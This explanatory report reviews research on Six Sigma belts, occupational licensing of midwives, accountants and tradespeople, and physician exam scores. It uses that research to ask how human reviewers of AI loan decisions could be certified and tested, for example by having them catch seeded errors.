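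ASQ tells candidates not to send charts or other documentation, although it may contact the champion with questions. It therefore relies largely on a manager's word. The Rochester Institute of Technology checks more closely. Its *Black Belt* requires a final project report, which the sponsor signs and an instructor then reviews and approves.

Even a real before-and-after improvement may not be due to the project. Suppose the share of loan files with a wrong income is usually about 4% but varies between 2% and 6% from month to month. A manager who starts a project after a 6% month will probably see an improvement even if the team does nothing. Candidates also choose which projects to submit, so their failures don't count against them. A project requirement is still better evidence than an exam alone, but one or two successes don't show how often someone succeeds.

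### Does the programme help firms?

Swink and Jacobs (2012) compared 200 firms that adopted Six Sigma with similar firms that did not. Their main measure was return on assets, a firm's profit as a share of the assets it uses to earn it. They used an event study, which estimates the effect of adoption as follows:

effect = (adopter's return after − before) − (matched firm's return after − before)

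If an adopter's return rose from 5% to 7% while its match's rose from 5% to 6%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. Subtracting the matched firm's change removes the effect of a boom or slump that hit both firms. It can't remove the effect of other changes at the adopter, such as a new chief executive who introduced Six Sigma and also closed two failing divisions. Swink and Jacobs reduced this problem by matching firms on industry, size and earlier returns in several ways.

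They found strong evidence that adoption raised return on assets, with little difference between manufacturers and service firms. Most of the gain came from lower indirect costs, which include administration, and sales grew slightly faster. Although Six Sigma is a method for reducing defects, direct costs such as materials and production labour did not improve significantly, and neither did the productivity of the firms' assets. It helps explain this pattern that many Six Sigma projects take place in offices. ASQ's examples of acceptable projects include faster recruitment and cheaper invoice processing.

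*Six Sigma, stock returns and operating performance* (Ozkan, Rubio and colleagues, 2017) found less favorable results among the largest American companies. It compared 108 Fortune 500 companies that had invested in Six Sigma training with 108 that had not, matched by size and industry. The Six Sigma companies' shares took at least four years to start outperforming those of their matches. Their staff numbers also grew more slowly, and they had less cash and similar assets to cover short-term debts.

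Both results can be true. Share prices depend on what investors already expect, so a company can become more profitable without its shares beating a rival's. Many other things can change in four years, so it is hard to attribute the eventual gain to training.

Ozkan and colleagues suspect that any value from Six Sigma comes at the expense of overloaded staff. Slower hiring is consistent with this, but it could also mean that better processes need fewer people, or that companies turn to Six Sigma when they are already cutting costs. Slower hiring may also explain part of the gain that Swink and Jacobs found, because office salaries are usually an indirect cost. If so, the saving would be a poor model for AI oversight, where fewer reviewers with more files each would probably miss more errors.

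Swink and Jacobs also found smaller gains at firms that already had ISO 9000 certification. ISO 9000 is a set of standards for quality management, and an outside auditor certifies the organisation, not its staff. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* followed every publicly traded American manufacturer with the certificate from 1987 to 1997. After their first certification, these firms improved their financial performance relative to similar uncertified firms. The size and timing of the gain depended on how the researchers chose the comparison firms, but three years after certification the gain was clear with every method.

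Six Sigma gains are smaller at firms with ISO 9000 certification. Certification may have already fixed some of the problems that Six Sigma would have fixed, but well-run firms, which have fewer problems to begin with, could also be more likely to seek certification. The smaller gains are therefore compatible with the view of some critics that ISO 9000 is too generic to improve a firm and mainly signals good management to customers.

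Comparing early and late adopters is a better test of whether Six Sigma is just a fashion. If late adopters were mostly copying others without changing their daily work, they should have gained less. *Performance effects of early and late Six Sigma adoptions* (2015) found that they gained significantly more on average. Late adoption worked better for large firms, firms in slow-changing industries, firms that sold mainly to other businesses and firms whose finances were already good, while early adoption worked better for firms with the opposite characteristics.

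So the programme probably does help many firms. But a firm that adopts Six Sigma trains people and also picks problems to work on, frees up staff time, starts collecting data and gets senior managers to follow the results. Any of these changes could raise profits even if the belts added nothing. A firm-level comparison also can't show whether Black Belts achieve more than Green Belts, because a typical adopter has both.

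### Does the belt make the person better?

In *Significant Factors of the Successful Lean Six-Sigma Implementation*, Papic, Mladjenovic and colleagues (2017) analysed 256 individual projects from 39 North American and European business units of Intier, a maker of car interiors. They compared each project's completion time, financial benefit and defect rate with what the team had planned, and combined the three into an overall score.

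Black Belt competence had the strongest influence on completion time, defects and overall success. Management support was the other main factor, according to the paper. Its effect was statistically significant, but on average it was small for defects and overall success. Choosing the right project also helped.

This finding is weak support for belts because "competence" did not mean holding one. The people rated were all Black Belts, and the researchers compared projects from the same wave of training. They coded competence as either high or low, but do not explain who made the judgement, by what criteria or when. If the ratings are sound, an employer who knew only that someone was a Black Belt would have missed what mattered most.

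The ratings may be unreliable. The statistical models explain about 88% or 89% of the variation in results, which is unusually high for projects that depend on people, budgets and luck. One possible reason is that whoever rated the Black Belts already knew how their projects had gone. A manager who saw a project finish late and over budget may well remember its leader as less competent. The ratings would then partly reflect the results they are supposed to predict.

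Experience is easier to measure, because a company can count the projects a person has led. *The role of experience in six sigma project success* (2012) analysed six years of successful and failed projects at a large American maker of consumer products. The team leader's experience had the strongest relationship with success, followed by the organisation's experience. Once the researchers accounted for these two, the individual members' experience and how often they had worked together made no difference.

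*Team leader experience in improvement teams*, by George Easton and Eve Rosenzweig of Emory University, also found that leaders did better if they had led projects of the same type and had worked with a variety of people. Having worked with the current team before did not help. The benefit of leading similar projects fits the German wound-care study, where training in the subject also seemed to help.

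Selection may explain part of the link between experience and success, because companies are likely to give more projects to leaders whose first ones went well. Even so, these results suggest that employers should ask Black Belts how many similar projects they have led. The belt may be a rough guide to this if the certifier requires projects, but it is a poor one if the certifier requires only an exam.

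Higher pay for certificate holders doesn't show whether belts improve performance. *Trainers' Perceptions of the Relative Importance of the Ten Topics* (DeRuntz and Meier, 2009) cites ASQ research in which people with ASQ certificates earned more, by as much as $12,000 a year for certified reliability engineers. They may earn more because the training taught them useful skills, because more capable people get certified, or because employers treat the certificate as a sign of ability. A company could learn more by choosing Green and Black Belts who had led the same number of projects, randomly assigning similar projects to them, and comparing the results.

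### A Black Belt from whom?

Any such comparison would apply mainly to the certifier whose belts it tested, because Motorola, consulting firms and ASQ each wrote their own Black Belt syllabus. DeRuntz and Meier put ASQ's share of Black Belt certificates at only about 20%. They quote the statistician Roger Hoerl, who complained that the title "certified Black Belt" means little unless one knows the criteria behind it. Some sellers have since offered belts for a fee with very little training.

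Seventeen years later there is still no agreed standard. *Lean Six Sigma competency frameworks* (Salentijn, Lameijer and Antony, 2026) compared 27 descriptions of what Lean Six Sigma staff should be able to do. These largely agreed on the technical core of statistics, structured problem-solving and the five project stages. They differed on leadership, on how much a Black Belt should know about designing experiments, and on which belts there should be.

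The researchers then asked 15 certified Black Belts to settle on a common list over three rounds. The panel agreed on most of the technical skills but disagreed about innovation, communication, cooperation and ethics. It placed Green Belts at Level 5 of the European Qualifications Framework, ordinary Black Belts at Level 6 (a bachelor's degree) and those who run programmes across a whole organisation at Level 7 (a master's degree). These levels describe how demanding each role is and don't show that any particular holder can do the job.

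ISO 18404 was supposed to solve this problem in 2015. Its introduction raises the question of how an organisation that advertises for a Black Belt can be sure of applicants' ability. The standard lists required competencies and provides for regular reviews of work. Green Belts keep a portfolio of evidence, which a more senior belt usually reviews every year. Black Belts also have a yearly internal review, and an "appropriate authority" reviews them every three years. The organisation chooses this authority, which may be one of its own departments, so it can follow the standard without an outsider ever examining its Black Belts' work.

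Supporters argue that a common standard would let people take a recognised qualification between employers and would drive out trainers who require little more than a fee for a belt. Critics reply that Lean can't have one standard because it has to suit each organisation. They also object that the standard fits small firms badly and leaves out the Yellow Belt, the level at which many ordinary staff would take part. People close to the standard's development have accused the critics of reading it selectively, and the critics have published a reply.

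*Assessing ISO 18404 standard applicability in the service sector* (Sony, Ramadan and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 15 experienced Black and Master Black Belts in service organisations. Few knew much about the standard, and most doubted that it suited their work. In an earlier international survey cited in the paper, 42% of practitioners had never heard of the standard and only 10% planned to apply it. Jiju Antony, one of the standard's leading critics, co-wrote both this paper and the 2026 comparison, so neither is a neutral account of the dispute. But low uptake is a problem for a common standard whichever side is right about its contents.

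The standard is unlikely to change soon. ISO deleted its project to revise the text on 9 June 2025 and confirmed the 2015 version within a week.

### What candidates thought of a more realistic exam

Salentijn and colleagues also tried out a different Black Belt exam format. In the Netherlands in 2024 and 2025, exams for the International Lean Six Sigma Institute replaced multiple-choice questions with realistic cases for candidates to work through. The researchers collected 200 usable written comments at the end of the exams.

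About two-thirds of the candidates stressed that the new exam was authentic, and most found it more realistic, relevant and demanding than multiple choice. More than half said they had to reason and apply ideas instead of recalling facts. Several liked that they could no longer guess. But about two in five reported difficulties, including time pressure, open-ended questions and uncertainty about how examiners would mark their answers.

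Candidates can judge whether an exam resembles their work, but they can't tell from sitting it whether high scorers will run better projects. The researchers did not link scores to later results, but they recommend that future studies do. The complaint about marking also matters, because if two examiners would give the same answer different grades, a pass depends partly on who marks it. An exam for AI overseers could avoid much of this trade-off by asking candidates to review realistic outputs that contain seeded errors. The task would resemble the job, and examiners would know in advance which outputs were wrong.

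### From planned projects to a stream of outputs

Findings about Six Sigma in one setting don't always hold in another. Baker, Almutairi and colleagues found in *Managing context in Six Sigma projects* that clear metrics and cooperation between departments, which contribute to success in large firms, were not important factors in smaller ones. AI oversight is a much bigger change of setting, so the findings may be even less likely to hold there.

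Skill at finding the cause of a known problem may not help much with noticing errors that nobody has pointed out. A Black Belt picks a known problem, spends weeks or months on it, and can measure whether it has shrunk. An overseer like Marta has a few minutes for each loan decision. Most of the decisions are right, but she doesn't know which ones are wrong and may never find out.

The difference also affects what proof a certifier can ask for. Suppose the bank's system is wrong once in 100 decisions, and Marta and Jonas each review a separate batch of 1,000, with about ten errors in each. If Marta catches four and Jonas seven, Jonas looks far better, but a gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if they were equally good. In ordinary work, Jonas could list the seven errors he caught on an overseer's version of the ASQ form, but not the three he missed.

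ASQ is right to reject simulated projects for Black Belts, because a real process shows whether they achieved anything. Overseers, however, are mostly better tested on simulated work, because a simulated batch can contain enough known errors to estimate their catch rate and enough correct outputs to estimate their false-flag rate.

Six Sigma practitioners already do something similar with factory inspectors. In an attribute agreement analysis, inspectors judge a set of parts, usually more than once, and the organisers know which parts are bad. The organisers count the bad parts each inspector accepts, the good parts each rejects, and how often each contradicts an earlier judgement. The bank could run the same exercise with loan decisions, and a good Black Belt would know how to set it up. That would be a better use of the Black Belt's training than assuming it qualifies them to do Marta's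 job.

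## Does requiring a licence raise the quality of work?

Six Sigma belts are optional, so a company can give the same project to someone without one. People without a required licence can't do the job at all, so licensing can affect the quality of work more. When American states first required midwives to hold a licence, about a century ago, fewer mothers died. Most other studies examine stricter requirements for occupations that were already licensed. Those requirements have usually reduced entry or raised prices without improving measured quality, though some of the measures would miss the most serious errors.

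### The arguments for and against

A homeowner can't see whether an electrician has wired a wall safely, and may find out only after a fire. If customers can't tell careful work from careless work, they won't pay extra for careful work, and careful electricians may leave the trade. A licence that requires training or an exam sets a minimum standard. The argument for licensing is strongest where mistakes are expensive or harm people who never chose the practitioner, such as investors who rely on a company's audited accounts.

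Critics, including the economist Milton Friedman, reply that licensing mainly benefits people who already have a licence. Training takes time and money, so fewer people enter the trade, and those already licensed can charge more. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that American licence holders earn 11% to 18% more than unlicensed workers. Customers who can't afford the higher price may hire someone worse or do the wiring themselves, so stricter rules could make the average job less safe even if every licensed electrician is better.

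Both arguments apply to AI oversight, with some changes. The bank can't see which wrong decisions Marta has missed, and her mistakes harm loan applicants, who didn't choose her. Applicants don't pay her directly, but if the law required a licence for her job, the bank would probably have to pay reviewers more or manage with fewer of them.

### Comparing places that changed the rules in different years

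Comparing licensed with unlicensed workers, like comparing certified with uncertified ones, can't separate the effects of selection and teaching. Researchers therefore compare states. They take the change in states that adopted a rule and subtract the change over the same years in states that did not. Swink and Jacobs used the same method for Six Sigma firms.

The method is more convincing when states adopt the rule in different years, because other events would then have to coincide with adoption in state after state to explain the result. But states may still pass licensing laws as part of wider reforms, so researchers check whether the adopting states were already improving faster before the law, and whether outcomes that the law shouldn't affect also improved.

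### Midwives without training

In the early twentieth century, American women typically gave birth at home, attended by either a doctor or a midwife alone. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births, roughly half of them from puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry on their hands and clothing. Many midwives had no formal training. A South Carolina health official described the typical midwife there as a grandmother or old family friend who helped at births and couldn't write her own name.

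Anderson and colleagues studied the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states adopted widely varying licensing requirements for midwives. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California, Washington and Wisconsin required applicants to have a diploma from a midwifery school and pass a state exam.

Laws requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8% across all births, including those that doctors attended. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if the laws affected only their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

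Several checks support the result. Deaths were not already falling faster in the adopting states before the laws. Deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth did not fall, which suggests that greater awareness of hygiene in those states does not explain the result. Birth attendants sometimes hid a death in childbirth by recording another cause, but deaths from the causes they were most likely to record instead did not become more common. The effect was clearest in towns, where officials seem to have enforced the laws more strictly, and was too small to distinguish from zero in the countryside.

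Under these laws, midwives learned to keep clean, recognise danger signs and call a doctor in time. Some states also banned them from using forceps or giving drugs, and some women presumably stopped practising because they couldn't get a licence. The study measures the combined effect, so it can't show how much came from teaching people and how much from keeping others out. Death records also don't show how often licensed midwives called a doctor needlessly, the equivalent of a false flag in AI oversight.

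### A fifth year of college for accountants

Certified public accountants (CPAs), who audit the accounts of American companies, traditionally needed 120 credit hours of college, about four years of study. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in 1983, which added about a year, and by 2018 every American licensing jurisdiction had done the same. Supporters expected the rule to attract better candidates and keep them in the profession longer.

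Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used the staggered adoption of the rule to estimate its effects. The number of people taking the licensing exam for the first time fell by 15%. The number who passed all four sections at one sitting fell by 10% and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. The profession lost good accountants and gained little from losing the weakest candidates, who would have failed the exam anyway. Strong candidates may have been deterred because they would have given up more earnings during the extra year.

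A certifier who looked only at the pass rate would have missed this loss and thought the rule had worked. After the rule, the average share of candidates who passed everything at once rose from 16% to 17%, but the average number who did so at each university per sitting fell from 3.75 to 2.87.

Barrios used LinkedIn career histories of about 17,600 CPAs in 11 states to test whether the accountants who qualified under the 150-hour requirement were better. They were promoted no faster than accountants of the same sex who started work in the same year without it. They also became partners no sooner and stayed no longer at a firm. Supporters had promised better communication skills, but Barrios found no sign of better writing in the job descriptions on the accountants' profiles.

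One reason may be that the extra study did not have to be relevant to the job. Most states did not require more accounting courses, so candidates could fill the additional 30 hours with a second major or with courses outside any degree. The rule was therefore a test of more college in general. A year of practice at finding errors in company accounts might have had a different effect.

A second study, *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2023), reached a similar conclusion using exam results, professional misconduct and job advertisements. It found that quality got worse or at best stayed the same. The New York accountants' publication The Trusted Professional quotes its conclusion that the rule left misconduct unchanged or slightly increased it. *The hidden cost of professional licensing*, a University of Amsterdam summary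 of this research, estimates that the rule led to 1,390 fewer CPAs from minority groups over ten years.

### Stricter rules for home repairs

Customers can judge some of a painter's or plumber's work themselves, and online reviews let them learn from other customers. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) analysed transactions on a large American website for hiring home-improvement professionals. It found that stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher customer satisfaction.

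In their 2020 working paper, Farronato and colleagues scored each state's rules for each trade on fees, exams, education, experience and similar requirements. Painting contractors in Massachusetts only had to pay $250. Plumbers in Rhode Island had to be at least 22 years old, pay $737, pass two exams, attend five hours of classes and have five years' experience. The researchers then compared jobs under stricter and looser rules, allowing for location and the type of job.

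Making licensing rules one standard deviation stricter raised the prices customers paid by 3.2% and reduced the number of quotes they received by 2.2%. The share of customers who left a five-star review, 48% on average, barely changed. Judging by the margin of error, any improvement was probably no larger than about one percentage point. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, stricter rules raised prices by over 20%. They may also have slightly increased five-star reviews for these jobs, but that result could easily be due to chance.

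This study compared rules of different strictness but, unlike the midwife study, didn't follow states as they changed their rules. It also left out trades in states with no statewide requirement, so it can't show what happens when a state introduces its first licence.

Customers paid little attention to licences when choosing whom to hire. Professionals were not noticeably more likely to get a job after the website displayed a badge showing it had verified their licence, but they were after their first customer review. Good reviews may partly replace licensing where customers can see the quality of the work, but loan applicants have no reviews of Marta to consult, and they couldn't choose someone else if they did.

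### What promotions and ratings can miss

| Occupation | Change or difference in rules | Measure of quality | Result | What the measure could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives | First licence | Mothers' deaths | 7% to 8% fewer | Injuries that weren't fatal, needless calls to doctors |
| Accountants | 120 to 150 credit hours | Promotion, time at a firm | No clear difference | False accounts that nobody noticed |
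| Home services | Stricter existing rules | Five-star reviews, repeat use of the website | No clear improvement | Hidden faults, rare accidents |

Maternal death is the best of these measures because it is serious, hard to overlook and closely tied to the work of one attendant. Promotion is a weaker measure of audit quality. An accountant may rise quickly by being good with clients, and the partners who decide on promotions may never learn about fraud the accountant missed.

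Barrios has some evidence that promotion is still informative. Accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster, so promotion data can be used to detect at least some differences between people. Across states, faster promotion and longer stays at a firm were also associated with better audits. Disciplinary records, which Sutherland and colleagues used, are closer to what clients and investors care about, but regulators can punish only the misconduct they learn about.

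Ratings have a similar problem. Suppose one repair in 500 has a dangerous hidden fault, and a stricter licence halves that number. Even if every customer discovered the fault and gave fewer than five stars, the share of five-star reviews would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The home-services study could not have detected that change, though preventing the faults might be worth far more than a 3% increase in price. Farronato and colleagues warn that their data may miss rare but costly mistakes and dangers that customers discover only later.

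The accountant and home-services studies therefore provide good evidence that stricter rules have drawbacks, but weaker evidence that they have no benefits. Promotions and customer satisfaction would be equally poor measures of the errors an AI overseer misses.

### The wider literature

The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies that measured the quality of licensed work. The Institute classified the link between licensing and quality as positive in five studies, negative in three and mixed in nine, and found no effect in the other twelve. It is an American advocacy group that opposes much occupational licensing, and it produced two of the studies, on florists and tour guides.

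Anderson and colleagues describe several of the same studies, and their descriptions fit the Institute's labels. Kleiner and Kudrle's study of dentists, labelled "no effect", found that Air Force recruits from states with the strictest requirements did not have healthier teeth than recruits from other states. It also found some evidence that basic dental care cost more in those states. Law and Kim's study of doctors, labelled "mixed", found fewer deaths from childbirth and appendicitis where requirements were stricter. The childbirth result came from only two years of data, so other changes could explain it.

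The third example shows a problem with counting labels. Kleiner and colleagues found that infant deaths were no lower where states barred nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, from prescribing controlled drugs. The label "no effect" is fair, but the study concerns what licensed nurses may do, not whether nurses should need a licence. The Institute's table doesn't separate studies of that question from studies of first licences or stricter requirements. It also counts each study once, regardless of how precise its estimate is or how well it measures quality, so the twelve studies that found no effect don't prove that licensing is useless.

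### Is the first requirement worth the most?

Anderson and colleagues suggest that introducing a licence where none existed may have a different effect from adjusting an existing one. The first requirement plausibly brings a larger benefit. If some midwives don't wash their hands, an hour of instruction can prevent many deaths. Once everyone has learned the basics, further training has fewer mistakes left to prevent, while each extra year costs at least as much as the one before.

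The contrast between midwives and accountants fits this explanation, but the two studies also measured quality differently. Researchers could count maternal deaths, but not the frauds that auditors missed. The dental study also used a direct measure, the condition of people's teeth, and still found no benefit from stricter requirements. Law and Kim's results for doctors suggest a benefit, but they are less reliable.

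The midwife study allows a comparison of licensing standards within one occupation. Maternal deaths fell by about 5% in states where basic instruction was enough for a licence, and by about the same amount where applicants had to pass an exam. Where they had to graduate from a midwifery school, deaths fell by about 13%. Only five states were in that last group, and the margin of error for the additional effect of schooling runs from about 18% fewer deaths to 3% more. The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out an additional benefit from schooling.

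Even the basic licences could require supervised practice. South Carolina was among the states with the lightest requirements, but its midwives still had to attend four deliveries under the supervision of a public health nurse, who could see whether they followed instructions. None of today's entry-level AI courses includes similar supervised practice, according to their providers' descriptions.

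The value of a requirement may therefore depend more on how closely it matches the mistakes people make than on whether it comes first. Midwives learned to prevent the infection that killed the most mothers, whereas accountants could meet the 150-hour rule without learning anything more about auditing.

### The bottom and top of an AI ladder

If first standards do help most, the lowest AI tier has the best chance of improving oversight, but only among staff who start without relevant training. A newly hired clerk who approves whatever the loan system recommends may be like the untrained midwife. But the doctors in the Lahore trial had medical degrees long before their 20 hours of AI training, so for them even a first AI certificate was an added requirement.

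The bank could also come closer to a licence by requiring staff to pass a practical test before they review loan decisions alone. It would have to enforce the rule even when the department is short of staff, because the midwifery laws seem to have worked best where officials enforced them. The test could cover the few serious errors the system makes most often, and when to pass a case to someone else.

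The bank should want evidence of a benefit before making the highest-level certificate compulsory. The 150-hour rule discouraged strong candidates as well as weak ones. An advanced AI certificate might also discourage experienced loan officers, who can probably find other work and may be among the best at resisting wrong advice from the system. If the requirement cut the number of reviewers by 15%, each remaining reviewer would have about 18% more files to check.

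A higher tier could still be worth this cost if it taught people to catch errors that those in the lower tier miss, as the midwifery schools may have done. In New York City, midwives had to attend at least 20 deliveries under a doctor's supervision. To earn an advanced AI certificate, Jonas might have to review several batches of loan decisions with an experienced officer, who would show him which errors he had missed and which correct decisions he had overturned.

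## Do exam scores and competence grades predict performance?

Employers often have to choose among people who are all licensed to do a job, so it would help them to know whether those with higher scores or grades do better work. Among American hospital doctors, those with higher scores on a standardised exam have slightly fewer patient deaths. Supervisors' grades have been a less reliable guide. Among New York teachers, certification status had almost no relation to how much pupils learned.

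### Two measures of the same doctors

After medical school, American doctors train for several years as residents. Their supervisors regularly grade them on "milestones" for medical knowledge, patient care, professionalism and other competencies. The grades run from novice to ready for unsupervised practice and beyond, much like the tiers of an AI certificate. Soon after residency, specialists in internal medicine can take the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam.

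Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared how well the ratings and the exam scores predicted patients' outcomes. They followed 6,898 doctors who finished training between 2016 and 2018 and then treated hospital patients. The data cover 455,120 hospital stays under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals, patients' characteristics and the doctors' years of experience.

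Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores had 8.0% lower seven-day mortality than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Their readmissions within seven days of leaving hospital were 9.3% lower. Doctors with high milestone ratings had no such advantage. Seven-day mortality was 2.7% higher for doctors with a high overall rating than for those with a low one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The separate medical knowledge rating did not predict any of the outcomes either.

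The confidence interval for the overall rating runs from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more. A high rating could therefore still be associated with modestly fewer deaths, but probably not with a reduction as large as the exam's 8%.

### What an 8% reduction amounts to

The 8% is a relative difference, a share of the deaths that would otherwise occur. The absolute difference also depends on how common deaths are:

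absolute difference ≈ baseline rate × relative difference

With a baseline of 3.5%, this gives 0.035 × 0.080 = 0.0028, or 2.8 deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The figures are approximate because the baseline is the average for all the doctors, not just the bottom quarter.

| Outcome | Baseline rate | Relative difference, top against bottom quarter | Absolute difference per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
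| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower | About 2.8 fewer |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower | About 3.1 fewer |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower | About 5.2 fewer |

One fewer death in about 360 stays matters across a country but is too small to detect in one doctor's record. The doctors in this study averaged 66 stays each, with two or three patients dying within a week. Over 66 stays, the expected difference between a high scorer and a low scorer is about 0.2 deaths. Chance variation would be much larger than that, so a hospital could not confirm the difference from its own records or assume that a particular high scorer was better than a particular low scorer.

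The same relative difference can be much bigger in absolute terms when the outcome is common. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises a study of 7,089 general internists and how often their patients received tests or treatments of little benefit. Of the patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a knowledge test, 28.6% received at least one such service in the year, compared with 31.0% of those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The relative difference is again about 8%, but the absolute difference is roughly 25 patients per 1,000.

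Needless tests are also these studies' closest equivalent to false flags. If high scorers had fewer patient deaths only because they were more cautious, they should have ordered more needless tests. They ordered fewer, which suggests that they are better at judging what each patient needs. The comparison is indirect, though, because the data on deaths and tests come from different groups of doctors.

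### Why supervisors' grades may say less

You can't use grades to tell people apart if nearly everyone gets the same one. Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, linked the ratings of 327 newly trained vascular surgeons to 4,213 operations on weakened arteries. On a five-point scale, where 4 means ready for unsupervised practice, the average rating six months before graduation was 4.03, and half of the surgeons were rated between 3.77 and 4.30.

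These ratings predicted complications only for surgeons from training programmes that gave low grades on average. For surgeons from programmes with an average rating of 3.5, each extra point was associated with half the odds of a major complication. There was no clear association at averages of 3.75, 4.0 or 4.25. Smith and colleagues suggest that the stricter programmes may guard against grade inflation and use more of the scale.

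That would be consistent with leniency explaining Gray's result, but the evidence is weak. Three-quarters of the programmes averaged 3.77 or more, so the positive finding depends on a small group. Some of the researchers also work for the organisation that runs the milestone system.

The timing of the grade may also matter. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) note in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* that ratings at graduation tend to be lenient, perhaps because programme directors mistake Level 4 for a graduation requirement. They and Smith's team therefore used ratings from six months earlier. Gray's team used ratings from the end of residency, when supervisors may have been least willing to give low ratings.

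Supervisors may also be grading qualities that don't show up in death rates. Chen and colleagues compared supervisors' communication and professionalism ratings of 1,349 doctors with 87,885 patient surveys from the doctors' first year of practice. Doctors with higher communication ratings got the top overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for doctors with lower ratings. The supervisors had noticed a difference that patients noticed too, and a written exam might well miss it.

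This can't explain why the rating for medical knowledge failed to predict deaths, since it was meant to measure the same thing as the exam. Hussaini and Milligan (2016), in *Correlations among evaluation systems of US internal medicine residents*, summarise earlier research in which supervisors' ratings of knowledge correlated with exam scores. But a rough measure of knowledge will predict deaths less well than a precise one. If the correlation between ratings and exam scores were 0.5, and the rating were related to deaths only through the knowledge that the exam tests, the expected difference would be about 4% instead of 8%. A study with Gray's margin of error could easily miss a difference that small.

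Referees for Britain's register of AI practitioners may also grade leniently, since a referee who has agreed to support an applicant like Jonas has little reason to mark him down.

### A second study, and its critics

Since 2022, doctors have been able to keep their ABIM certification by answering up to 30 open-book questions every three months, with immediate feedback on each answer, instead of sitting a long exam every ten years. ABIM (2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took this test and more than 260,000 of their patients' hospital stays. Seven-day mortality was again about 8% lower for patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter than for patients of those in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within seven days were 5% lower. The absolute difference in mortality is larger than in the 2024 study because more of these patients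 died (just over 5% in the bottom quarter, calculated from these figures).

The patients were in hospital during the two years before their doctors began the test. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, a critique on a website for doctors, calls this the study's most glaring problem. This timing means the test can't have caused the better results. It is less of a problem for the claim that the scores reflect how well doctors practise, because a doctor's knowledge probably doesn't change much in two years.

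Sensible Medicine also objects that the doctors had chosen to take this test, that other reasonable analyses of the data might show no difference, and that a hospital doctor is only one of many influences on whether a patient survives the week. It goes too far in dismissing the gap in deaths as "pure noise". The confidence interval, 0.5 to 7.7 fewer deaths per 1,000, is wide but excludes zero, and the 2024 study found nearly the same relative difference with another exam. A small difference would also be expected if the doctor is only one influence among many. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the US medical licensing exam, differences between physicians accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death and differences between hospitals for 12%.

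The objection about conflicts of interest is harder to answer. ABIM sells the exams and employs Gray, who led the 2024 study and was corresponding author of the 2025 one. According to Sensible Medicine, three of the four authors in 2025 were ABIM employees. Their employment doesn't make the numbers wrong, but two studies from the same group could share mistakes, so an outside team's analysis of the data would be more useful than a third study from ABIM.

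### Predicting good work without causing it

Bruce Landon, a Harvard professor who worked on the 2024 study, said in ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) that the exams measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". This may be true, but the study can't establish it, because exam scores could predict which doctors will treat patients well even if the knowledge tested isn't what improves outcomes.

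One possibility is that high scorers get better opportunities. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), which criticises a similar study of licensing-exam scores, points out that training programmes use those scores to choose residents. A small advantage at age 25 can lead to better teachers and better jobs, which may be what helps the patients. Gray's team adjusted for differences between the hospitals where the doctors later worked, but that doesn't remove the effect of where they trained. High scorers may also be more conscientious, both in revising for exams and in checking drug doses.

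Even if doctors' knowledge saves lives, the exam may only measure what they already know. Neither ABIM study compared doctors who took an exam with similar doctors who did not. Preparing for a test may teach people something. In *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, a survey of 1,015 endocrinologists who took the repeated test, 95% said they had learned from answering the questions, and about half said they had changed their patients' care or planned to. But these are self-reports, and the survey can't show whether patients did better. Sensible Medicine proposes a randomised trial of the test against ordinary continuing education, which could settle the question.

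If a score predicts good work, the bank can use it to choose reviewers, whatever the reason for the link. But it should be careful about rewarding high scores. Once a promotion depends on the score, staff will study for the exam itself, and a high score may no longer identify the people who read files carefully.

The exam's subject also matters. ABIM tests doctors on medicine, the subject of their daily decisions, so its results are better evidence for testing Marta on lending than on AI literacy.

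People who know what to do don't always do it. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which patients of doctors with exam scores in the top quarter were 17% more likely to receive all three recommended elements of diabetes care. But doctors with very high scores met all three standards only 40% of the time.

### Certified and uncertified teachers

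In schools, yearly pupil tests measure each person's work more directly. Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, studied New York City teachers of pupils aged roughly 9 to 14. Teacher certification in the United States is legally closer to a licence, but the city hired many teachers without it because of a shortage. Others came through the Teaching Fellows programme, which gave recruits seven weeks of training and put them in classrooms while they studied for certification. Fewer than 15% of applicants became Fellows, because the programme rejected many and others declined the offer or did not finish the training.

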